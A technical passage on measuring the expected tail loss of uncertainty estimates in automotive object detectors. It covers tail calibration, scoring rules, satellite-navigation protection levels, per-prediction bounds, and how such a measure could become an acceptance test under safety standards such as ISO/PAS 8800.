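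The two methods also select different cases. ETL selects those with the largest errors relative to σ, whereas tail calibration selects those with extreme true values, such as very high closing speeds. A tester can still apply the occurrence check to normalized residuals by using |r| as Y. The forecast is then the same for every object, and Allen and colleagues prove that for an unchanging forecast, occurrence at ever higher thresholds is all that matters. Detector A, with its ten failures at |r| = 10 among 10,000 objects, has an ETL of 3.6. So does a detector with normal errors whose σ is always too small by a factor of 1.26. Counting the residuals above several thresholds separates them:

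| Threshold for the absolute residual | Perfect model | Detector A | Every σ too small by a factor of 1.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 100 | 110 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 10 | 0.7 |

Tail calibration is less informative than ETL about how bad the failures are, because Z cannot exceed 1. Z is practically 1 whether a failure has an |r| of 10 or 1,000, whereas ETL reflects the difference.

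### Training for the tail and correcting it afterwards

Weather forecasters often train and compare models with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the squared distance between the predicted distribution and a step at the true value:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

Here 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the true value y is at most z, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same unit as the forecast quantity. For the car that the detector placed at 46 metres instead of 41, CRPS is 3.0 metres if σ is 5 metres, 4.7 metres if σ is 0.5 metres, and 5.0 metres if σ is 5 millimetres. Once the error is many times larger than σ, the score hardly depends on σ. Like NLL, CRPS would rank detector A ahead of detector B, which is slightly less precise but never fails.

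The threshold-weighted CRPS integrates only over values of z beyond a threshold, a setting that ETL lacks. A tester who cares about nearby objects could count only distances below 20 metres, and the error at 41 metres would then contribute almost nothing.

In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) used both ideas to train forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. Their threshold was 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded. They compared a linear model, a neural network that outputs a truncated normal distribution, and a generative network that outputs 250 possible wind speeds. None was reliably calibrated in the tail when trained with plain CRPS. The linear model looked well calibrated overall, but its predicted tail was too light.

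They then added a second term to the training objective. It was either the threshold-weighted CRPS or a direct penalty on tail miscalibration, which combines the occurrence and severity errors into an average gap from the ideal. The table shows how much miscalibration changed on later data compared with plain CRPS training:

| Model | Miscalibration | Direct tail penalty | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
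|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail | −65% | −45% |
| | Overall | +187% | +14% |
| Neural network | Tail | −2% | −49% |
| | Overall | +16% | −10% |
| Generative network | Tail | −57% | −49% |
| | Overall | +42% | −1% |

The linear model's overall miscalibration was small to begin with, so even with the 187% increase, the tail improved by more in absolute terms than the rest deteriorated. Still, the threshold-weighted score improved the tail more reliably and with less deterioration elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues also tried penalizing severity alone, which made the forecasts much worse by every other measure because the penalty did not constrain the predicted frequency of strong winds.

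Tail calibration can vary widely between training runs of the same network, which matters for anyone who tests only one trained version. Wessel and colleagues found this as a side result when they trained each type of network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions of each type had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but for the network with the truncated normal distribution, tail calibration ranged from reasonable to severely wrong.

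Retraining is not always possible, for example if a supplier delivers a finished model. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) instead corrects the model's predictions using a separate set of labelled data. The method, PostTail, learns one function that adjusts the predicted probability of exceeding the threshold and another that redistributes probability within the predicted tail according to the observed values of Z. The distribution keeps its shape below the threshold.

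On eight standard regression datasets, with the threshold at the 90% quantile of the training data, PostTail reduced the average tail miscalibration from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points. An ordinary correction of the whole distribution reduced it only to 16.5, and training with the direct tail penalty reduced it to 15.0. The best combination, training with the threshold-weighted CRPS followed by PostTail, reduced it to 12.9, which is still a large error. PostTail beat the ordinary correction in only 80 of 120 comparisons.

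Scarce data are again the main obstacle, because the severity correction learns only from cases above the threshold. With 50 such cases, the DKW inequality guarantees at 95% confidence only that the observed cumulative distribution of Z is within 0.19 of the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations with very few such cases, the correction sometimes made calibration worse unless Shahroudi and Kull weakened it to account for the small number of cases. None of these studies tested a perception system.

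### Elicitability

Whether a better score could have distinguished the 100 networks, which had nearly equal CRPS but very different tails, depends partly on elicitability. A property of a distribution is elicitable if there is a score S(x, y), for a report x and an outcome y, whose expected value is uniquely minimized when x is the true value of the property. The mean is elicitable because the squared error (x − y)² is such a score. Quantiles, including value at risk, are also elicitable.

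ETL is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring function gives the true ETL the lowest expected score for every distribution. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) traces this result to Weber (2006) and Gneiting (2011). If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, any mixture of them must have that value too. For example, if a report of 10 gives the lowest expected score for daytime data and also for night-time data, it must do so for the combined data, because the expected score of the mixture is a weighted average of the two expected scores. ETL does not follow this rule. Suppose 0.5% of a detector's daytime residuals have |r| = 19, 2% of its night-time residuals have |r| = 10, and all others have |r| = 1. ETL at 0.99 is 10 by day and 10 by night, but 12.25 for an equal mixture.

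Fissler and Ziegel (2016) solved the problem by scoring ETL together with value at risk, as Brehmer and Strokorb report. Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimization formula shows how this can work. For positive losses, one suitable score for a reported quantile v and a reported ETL e is

S(v, e, y) = log e + [v + max(y − v, 0) / (1 − α)] / e

The expected value of the square bracket is lowest when v is the true quantile, and it then equals the true ETL. For any fixed value M of the bracket, log e + M/e is lowest at e = M. So the expected score is lowest when v and e are both correct. For detector A, the correct pair (2.6 and 3.6) has an expected score of 2.29, compared with 2.32 for a perfect model's pair (2.58 and 2.89).

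All this applies to predictions of ETL, for example when two suppliers state in advance what ETL their software will have on a certain road, or when someone trains a network to predict ETL for each image. The suppliers or the network would also have to give the quantile. A tester who computes ETL from the residuals of two finished detectors is measuring it rather than predicting it, so they don't need a score.

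### Why a good average score proves little about the tail

Brehmer and Strokorb's main theorem covers proper scoring rules, which rate a whole predicted distribution. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. A forecaster who reports the mixture λF + (1 − λ)G, with a small λ, has an expected score that exceeds the best possible one by at most

λ / (1 − λ) · [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

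where S(G, F) is the expected score for reporting G when F is true. As λ shrinks, this difference approaches zero. But however small λ is, the far tail of the mixture is as heavy as that of F. So for every proper scoring rule, there are forecasts with the wrong kind of tail whose expected score is as close to perfect as one likes. Weighting the tail does not help, and Allen and colleagues show that using several scoring rules at once does not either.

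Suppose the residuals are standard normal, but the forecast mixes in 0.1% of a Cauchy distribution. The expected NLL rises by at most 0.001, although the forecast implies an infinite ETL. This forecast overstates the risk of large errors. If the predicted tail is too light instead, a very large error in the test data can raise NLL sharply, whereas CRPS grows only in proportion to the error.

The properties that the theorem rules out, such as the tail index and the largest possible value, depend only on the extreme end of a distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb describe ETL as less extreme and easier to score. Their theorem is therefore no objection to measuring ETL on a test set, and if anything supports doing so, because a model with an excellent NLL or CRPS may still have a bad tail.

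ETL alone is unsuitable for ranking models because it ignores accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule, since overstating σ lowers it. A proper scoring rule is safer, but the ranking can depend on which rule is used. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, point out that all strictly proper rules favour the true distribution but can rank imperfect models differently. It makes sense to rank models by a proper score suited to the application and to use ETL to look for models whose tail losses are large enough to rule them out.

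### Protection levels

Satellite navigation for aircraft has a longer tradition of dealing with rare errors, and developers of road vehicles have begun to adopt its methods. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two central quantities. The alert limit is the largest position error that the vehicle can tolerate. The protection level, which the navigation system recalculates for each position estimate, is a bound that the true error may exceed only with a tiny probability, known as the integrity risk. If the protection level is higher than the alert limit, the vehicle must not rely on the position. The dangerous case is an error above the alert limit while the protection level is below it, because the vehicle then gets no warning.

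In one set of requirements that Saleh and colleagues cite for a mid-size car on a motorway, the sideways error must be below 0.24 metres in 95% of cases, and the alert limit is 0.72 metres, with at most one failure in 100 million hours. Even when errors meet the 95% requirement, how often they exceed the alert limit depends heavily on the tail of their distribution. Errors that just meet the requirement exceed 0.72 metres about four times in a billion estimates if they are normally distributed, but about once in 400 if they follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

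ETL at 0.99 is of little use for probabilities this small because it averages over events that are millions of times more common. Unlike a protection level, it also gives no limit in metres for the present moment.

### How an overbound works

A probability of one in a billion is too small to measure directly, so navigation engineers replace the observed error distribution with an overbound, a simple distribution whose tails are at least as heavy. For errors centred on zero, this means that for every distance x, the probability of an error beyond x on either side is at least as high under the overbound as in the data.

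The method owes its usefulness to a result by DeCleene from 2000. A position error is a weighted sum of the errors in the measured distances to several satellites. If these errors are independent, and if both they and their overbounds are symmetric with a single peak, the weighted sum of the overbounds is an overbound for the position error. With normal overbounds, the protection level for an integrity risk of one in a billion is then simply

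protection level = 6.11 · √(Σᵢ sᵢ² σᵢ²)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the overbound for satellite i and sᵢ is the weight of that satellite in the position estimate. The factor 6.11 is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds, in either direction, once in a billion cases.

A normal overbound for heavy-tailed errors needs a large σ to cover the tail, which makes it far too wide in the middle. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* by combining two distributions. They use a narrow Cauchy distribution for the common small errors and a normal distribution further out, where the Cauchy tail would be much too heavy. They prove that the combination keeps the property DeCleene's result requires.

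In a simulation, 90% of the errors had a standard deviation of 1 metre and the other 10% had a standard deviation of 10 metres. The best normal overbound had a standard deviation of 8.72 metres. The new method used the same normal tail but a Cauchy core with a scale of 0.83 metres, and reduced the vertical protection level by 15% on average. The tighter core helps because a position is calculated from several distances, and most of them have ordinary errors at any given time.

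They also used an hour of measurements from Hong Kong, where buildings reflect the signals. They calculated protection levels from 4,562 errors for a risk of one in a billion. These levels were 21% lower on average than those from an earlier overbound for heavy tails and 48% lower than those from a widely used normal overbound. The actual vertical error never exceeded 2.89 metres and stayed below the protection level throughout.

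Extrapolating from 4,562 errors to a probability of one in a billion is somewhat doubtful. Even if the errors were independent, which errors from one hour in one place hardly are, the data could only show that something never observed has a probability below about one in 1,500. Any claim about smaller probabilities depends on assuming that the tail continues like a normal distribution. The simulation shows how this can fail, because its true distribution is known. Its far tail is that of the component with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the tail of an overbound with a σ of 8.72 metres falls below it from about 37 metres onwards. For a single distance, the limit that should be exceeded once in a billion times is 53 metres, but the true error exceeds it about ten times in a billion. Extreme value fits also extrapolate beyond the data, but they estimate how heavy the tail is.

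Perception developers could overbound normalized residuals in the same way, by multiplying every σ by the smallest factor k that makes a normal distribution cover the observed tail. For detector A, 0.1% of the residuals have |r| = 10. A normally distributed error exceeds 3.29 standard deviations equally often, so k must be 10/3.29, or about 3.04. Scaling σ by the ratio of ETL to its ideal value, which is only 1.26, would leave the ten failures far outside the predicted range. The overbound covers them, but it makes the planner keep three times the necessary distance from the other 9,990 objects. Combining the overbounds of several video frames would be riskier, because errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent.

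### Protection levels from camera images

For satellites, the weights sᵢ follow from geometry, but no comparable formula relates the pixels of a camera image to a position error. In *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, Gupta and Gao (2021) used a neural network to relate the two, and to their knowledge were the first to do so.

Gupta and Gao's network compares a camera image with a three-dimensional laser map as seen from an assumed position, and estimates how far that position is from the true one. It also reports a covariance matrix for the noise in this estimate. To assess how reliable the network itself is, they repeat the comparison from many assumed positions around the vehicle's estimated one. The offsets between these positions are known, so each repetition gives another estimate of the same position error, and a perfect network would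 give the same answer every time. The method gives outliers less weight, combines the estimates into a mixture of normal distributions, and uses this mixture to calculate protection levels for the sideways, lengthwise and vertical directions.

Gupta and Gao report that these bounds were reliable on real data from urban streets. But each bound depends on the accuracy of the uncertainties used to compute it. If the network makes the same mistake from every assumed position, for instance because the map shows a building that has since changed, the estimates agree and the protection level is too small. Reducing the weight of outliers may also suppress the only correct estimate. A tester could look for such failures by dividing each actual error by its protection level and examining the largest ratios, much as ETL does with σ.

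### Bounds for a single prediction

*Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) presents a warning for individual predictions that works with any trained model and any measure of loss, such as distance error in metres. The method, LOCUS, splits labelled data not used in training into two halves. It uses one half to train a second model that predicts the distribution of the loss from the input, such as an image of an object. With the other half, it checks where the actual losses fell within their predicted distributions and finds the level t that 99% of them stayed below. For a new input x, the bound U(x) is the loss at level t of the predicted distribution.

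If the labelled data and the new case are independent draws from the same source, the new loss is at most U(x) with at least 99% probability. This holds even if the second model is poor, though the bounds are then less informative. One version raises the bound where similar examples were scarce, to be more careful with unfamiliar inputs.

A vehicle could then accept only detections with a bound of, for example, 2 metres or less and treat the others with caution. If an accepted detection is wrong by more than 2 metres, its error also exceeds its own bound, which happens in at most 1% of cases. So at most 1% of all detections are both accepted and wrong by more than 2 metres. But if the vehicle accepts only a fifth of its detections, up to 5% of those could be wrong by that much. Barreto and colleagues give another procedure that directly limits the share of large errors among accepted cases.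 Across 13 regression benchmarks, they found that LOCUS ranked predictions by risk effectively and let through fewer large losses than common rules of thumb.

LOCUS is designed around the loss because a model's uncertainty can be a poor guide to it. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data can be far off even where the data have little noise, and a σ that reflects only the noise is small there. ETL would show that a test set contains such cases, and LOCUS could indicate which new inputs resemble them. To target the same fault as ETL, a developer could use |r| as the loss. With a perfect σ and normal errors, the bound would be about 2.58 for every object. A bound of 8 for an object would mean that σ has often been much too small for similar objects, and the planner could widen its margin.

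However, the bound is a quantile, so like value at risk, it does not reflect how large the errors beyond it are. If nothing in the images distinguishes detector A's ten failures from its ordinary detections, the bound stays near 2.6 for the failures too. The guarantee still holds no matter how large those failures are, because a failure rate of one in a thousand is well within the permitted 1%.

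## Turning the measure into an acceptance test

Before testing a detector for use in a vehicle, a developer needs to set a rule for deciding whether its ETL is good enough. The framework that Sicking and colleagues published with Volkswagen researchers in 2022 describes how to write such rules. Each rule, or acceptance criterion, consists of a data specification, a measure and a threshold.

They start from plain-language requirements, for example that a car may overtake a cyclist only if it is highly certain of staying at least 1 metre away throughout. The test images for this requirement should all contain a cyclist, mostly close to the car and mostly in towns. Sicking and colleagues do not give a measure or threshold for this example. With ETL, the complete criterion might be:

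| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Data specification | Cyclists within 20 metres of the vehicle on town streets, by day and by night, with one randomly chosen frame from each of 3,000 encounters |
| Measure | ETL at 0.99 for the sideways distance to the cyclist |
| Threshold | Upper 95% confidence limit below 5 |

The threshold applies to the upper confidence limit because a detector can get a good point estimate by luck, especially on a small test set. Suppose a minimum σ of 20 centimetres and a matching distance of 2 metres cap |r| at 10. If 1,000 residuals exactly match those of a perfect model, ETL is 2.89, but the two-rank calculation used earlier gives an upper limit of 5.9, so the detector fails. With 3,000 such residuals, the limit is about 4.1 and the detector passes. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to collect more data.

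### Where the threshold comes from

The 5 in the table is arbitrary. A justified threshold would follow from the harm society is willing to accept, such as a maximum rate of collisions with cyclists. But that rate describes the whole vehicle. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that only an entire system can be safe or unsafe, not a neural network inside it. To derive a threshold for the detector from the collision rate, a developer has to estimate how often the vehicle meets cyclists, how many detector errors the tracker corrects, and how often the planner can still avoid a collision after an error. Sicking and colleagues call this derivation inevitably qualitative and say it needs additional assumptions.

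Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, put numbers on it. They describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The system has to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, and each hazardous scenario gets a share of the permitted injury rate. For brief scenarios, the rate is

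injury rate = scenario rate × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

where each probability assumes that the preceding events have occurred.

In one of their examples, a vehicle has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the car's path. (They chose the numbers to explain the method, not to be realistic.) The car meets this situation once every 50 hours, always collides if it does not react, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the scenario may cause one fatal accident per billion hours, the permitted probability of not reacting is

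10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one in two million encounters. ETL at 0.99 is far too coarse to check this. Even if |r| were 10 in one of every 200,000 detections, which is ten times the permitted rate, ETL would rise by less than 0.004.

Redundancy loosens the requirement for each sensor. In the example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensor systems (camera, radar and laser scanner) detect the obstacle. If the systems fail independently and equally often, each can be allowed to fail in about one of 2,450 encounters.

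This is still hard to translate into a threshold for ETL. If every failure has an |r| of 10 and σ is otherwise perfect, a failure rate of one in 2,450 gives an ETL of 3.2. If the failures have an |r| of 50, the same rate gives 4.8. An ETL of 3.2 can also occur without any failures if every σ is 10% too small. A given ETL guarantees only that the share of residuals of 10 or more is at most ETL/1,000. Guaranteeing one in 2,450 this way would require an ETL of 0.41 or less, but even a perfect model has an ETL of 2.89. Counting failures is more direct, since about 7,300 independent encounters without a failure would demonstrate the required rate with 95% confidence.

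Redundancy also reduces the amount of test data needed. In another example from Werling and colleagues, the three sensors miss a pedestrian in 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 encounters. They estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1) / (encounters + 2), so that a sensor without failures does not count as perfect. Combining the three estimates gives a failure probability of about one in 90,000 for the whole system. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If glare or heavy rain disabled two of them together in one of 10,000 encounters, the system would fail at least that often, which is 200 times the rate permitted for the blocked lane.

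The formula treats a failure as all or nothing, but a sensor that detects an obstacle late may still prevent a serious accident. Werling and colleagues therefore model the distance at which each sensor first locates the obstacle accurately enough, and give complete failures a separate probability. A simulation combines these with the car's speed, the obstacle's position and other factors to calculate the speed of any collision and the risk of injury. In the blocked-lane example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, compared with an assumed 0.15 for human drivers in all situations.

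In the example, speed contributed most to the risk, so the developers limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the neighbouring lanes, rather than improving the sensor. If they had derived a threshold for the detector before this change, it would have been stricter than necessary afterwards.

The braking rule in this example does not use a separate σ for each detection, so ETL does not apply to it. For a vehicle whose tracker and planner do use σ, a developer could derive a threshold with a similar simulation. The simulation would draw paired errors and σ values from test recordings, then increase the worst residuals until the injury rate reached its limit. The ETL at that point would be the threshold, but only for that tracker, planner and tail shape. Nobody appears to have published such a derivation for ETL.

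To get around this problem, Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest measuring the share of faults that the uncertainty estimate reveals, which engineers call the diagnostic coverage. They argue that this is enough because, to a safety engineer, a fault is either present or absent. Suppose a distance error above 2 metres counts as a fault, and the vehicle treats every detection with a σ above 1 metre as unreliable. If 40 of 10,000 detections have such a fault and σ exceeds 1 metre for 30 of them, the coverage is 75%. The ten unnoticed faults make up 0.1% of detections, a figure that a developer can use in a risk calculation much more easily than an ETL. The test also has to count false alarms, because a detector that always reported a large σ would reach 100% coverage. Coverage is less suitable for a Kalman filter, which uses the value of σ itself, than for software that uses σ as a warning.

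### Objects without a residual

A cyclist the detector misses has no residual and so does not affect ETL. Suppose a test contains 1,000 cyclists, ten of them half hidden by parked cars. Detector C misses these ten but is perfectly calibrated on the rest, so its ETL is about 2.9. Detector D finds all 1,000, but its |r| is 6 for each of the ten half-hidden cyclists, which gives an ETL of 6. With a threshold of 5, C would pass and D would fail, although most people would consider D safer for cyclists.

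A developer can lower ETL by making the detector report fewer objects. Detectors give each box a confidence score and discard boxes that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more low-confidence detections, which probably include many of those with the worst residuals.

The published ETL values for SqueezeDet on KITTI also leave out some objects that the network did detect. Besides excluding boxes with an overlap of 0.1 or less, Sicking and colleagues discarded every cluster of four or fewer boxes from the 50 runs, because so few boxes do not give a meaningful standard deviation. A cyclist detected in only four of the 50 runs therefore counted as undetected, even though such disagreement between runs is a sign of high uncertainty. Discarding these clusters is reasonable when comparing two training methods, but in an acceptance test it would remove some of the least reliable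 detections.

A separate criterion for missed objects works better than giving each one a large residual. If the detector missed 2% of cyclists and each counted as |r| = 10, the worst 1% would all be missed cyclists, and ETL would be 10 however good or bad σ was. The separate criterion would use the same data specification, measure the share of cyclists missed, and have its own threshold.

A test for networks that classify every pixel of an image can also require high uncertainty in areas that contain undetected objects, as Sicking and colleagues suggest. A detector that reports σ only for its boxes cannot meet this requirement, because undetected objects have no box.

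### Rare classes and unfamiliar conditions

If a class of road users is rare, even frequent failures on it may be too few to fill the worst 1% of the pooled residuals. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 road users, 50 of them in wheelchairs. Ten of the wheelchair users have |r| = 6, and all other residuals are standard normal. The pooled ETL is 3.2, well below the threshold of 5, although the detector's σ is badly wrong for one wheelchair user in five.

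For wheelchair users alone, ETL is 6, but 50 residuals are too few for a reliable test at a tail level of 0.99. Counting the residuals that exceed 2.58 is easier. A perfect model would average about one such residual per 100, while this detector has at least ten among 50. For rare classes, such a count can reveal a problem long before there are enough data for ETL.

The count is possible only if the labels distinguish the class. To compare six datasets, Sicking and colleagues merged their classes into pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and discarded some rare ones. For safety work, Aravantinos and Schlicht instead recommend listing a missed pedestrian, a missed bicycle and a car mistaken for a pedestrian as separate faults.

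Dangerous situations also need separate tests. Sicking and colleagues warn that σ may be too small in critical scenes and too large in harmless ones, and that these errors can cancel out in a whole-dataset score such as ECE. They suggest testing on subsets such as pedestrians within the vehicle's braking distance. A threshold meant for a whole dataset may not suit such a subset, so each subset may need its own.

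A pass applies only to the conditions in the data specification. Sicking and colleagues tested detectors on datasets they had not been trained on. The results were poor when detectors trained on the other, mostly daytime, datasets were tested on the night images of the Nightowls dataset, and vice versa. ETL can be even more sensitive to such changes than ECE, as the results for the small networks showed.

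Sicking and colleagues argue that the uncertainty estimate should work over a wider range of inputs than the detector itself, because one of its purposes is to show when the detector has become unreliable. The acceptance test should therefore include some conditions in which the detector is likely to fail, and check whether σ grows in them. This can mean testing σ in snow even if the vehicle is not meant to drive in snow.

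After a software update, the network may fail on different objects. Sicking and colleagues leave open how far test results for the old version can carry over to the new one.

### Tuning to the score

Once developers know that a detector must reach a certain score, they may improve the score without improving the detector. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value when it becomes a target.

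Repeated testing is the simplest way to get a detector accepted when its ETL is too high. With a valid 95% limit, such a detector passes at most 5% of tests. If a developer tests 20 such detectors, each on new data, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Reusing the same test data lowers this chance because the results are more alike, but it also lets the developer tune the network to those images.

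Werling and colleagues therefore recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data. Sicking and colleagues suggest hiding some or all of the test cases, as the organizers of machine learning competitions do. They also suggest that testers act as attackers who keep looking for inputs on which σ is wrong.

Hidden data do not prevent every kind of tuning. Some changes lower ETL on any test set, and the tester needs other figures to notice them:

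| Change that lowers ETL | Figures that reveal it |
|---|---|
| Overstating every σ | ECE and mean σ |
| Discarding doubtful detections | Share of missed objects |
| Matching only boxes very close to the label | Share of missed objects and number of unmatched boxes |
| Leaving difficult cases out of the data specification | Number of objects by class, distance and weather |

A good test score is also weak evidence if the same score was the training objective. For a model trained on NLL, Sicking and colleagues recommend testing with an alternative such as ECE to detect overfitting to NLL. They also advise that experts from different fields write the criteria independently, then consider whether a system could meet all of them without serving the criteria's purpose.

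With several criteria, the developer has to decide in advance how to combine the results. Sicking and colleagues allow either a strict rule, under which the detector must pass every test, or a more flexible one that weights the tests. Under the strict rule, if each test wrongly passes a bad detector at most 5% of the time, a detector that violates any one criterion has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. However, good detectors fail more often, because each additional test is another chance to fail through bad luck or a lack of data.

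### Numerical limits in standards

Developers are unlikely to find a ready-made threshold in the current safety standards. The most specific one for this purpose is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many applications in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document instead sets out principles, and each project has to develop its own safety argument from them. According to its scope statement, it also does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

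ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on deriving requirements to manage uncertainty and on designing metrics and thresholds. An annex covers typical performance metrics for machine learning, but it is informative, meaning it offers guidance and sets no requirements. The August 2024 draft also put confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification in an informative annex. By February 2026, ISO had marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

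ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise because perception or decision-making is not good enough, even though nothing is broken. According to Werling and colleagues, it suggests that developers of highly automated vehicles break down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance requirements for its components, but is vague about how. They add that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done. A threshold for ETL would have to come from this breakdown.

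UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. A developer could include an ETL test in that evidence, but would have to justify the test's threshold.

Standards bodies have also begun to address uncertainty estimates directly. The German specification *Artificial Intelligence* (DIN, 2024) is about uncertainty quantification in machine learning. BSI, the British standards body, lists a project on the same subject and cites the need for "objectively verifiable criteria" as one reason for it.
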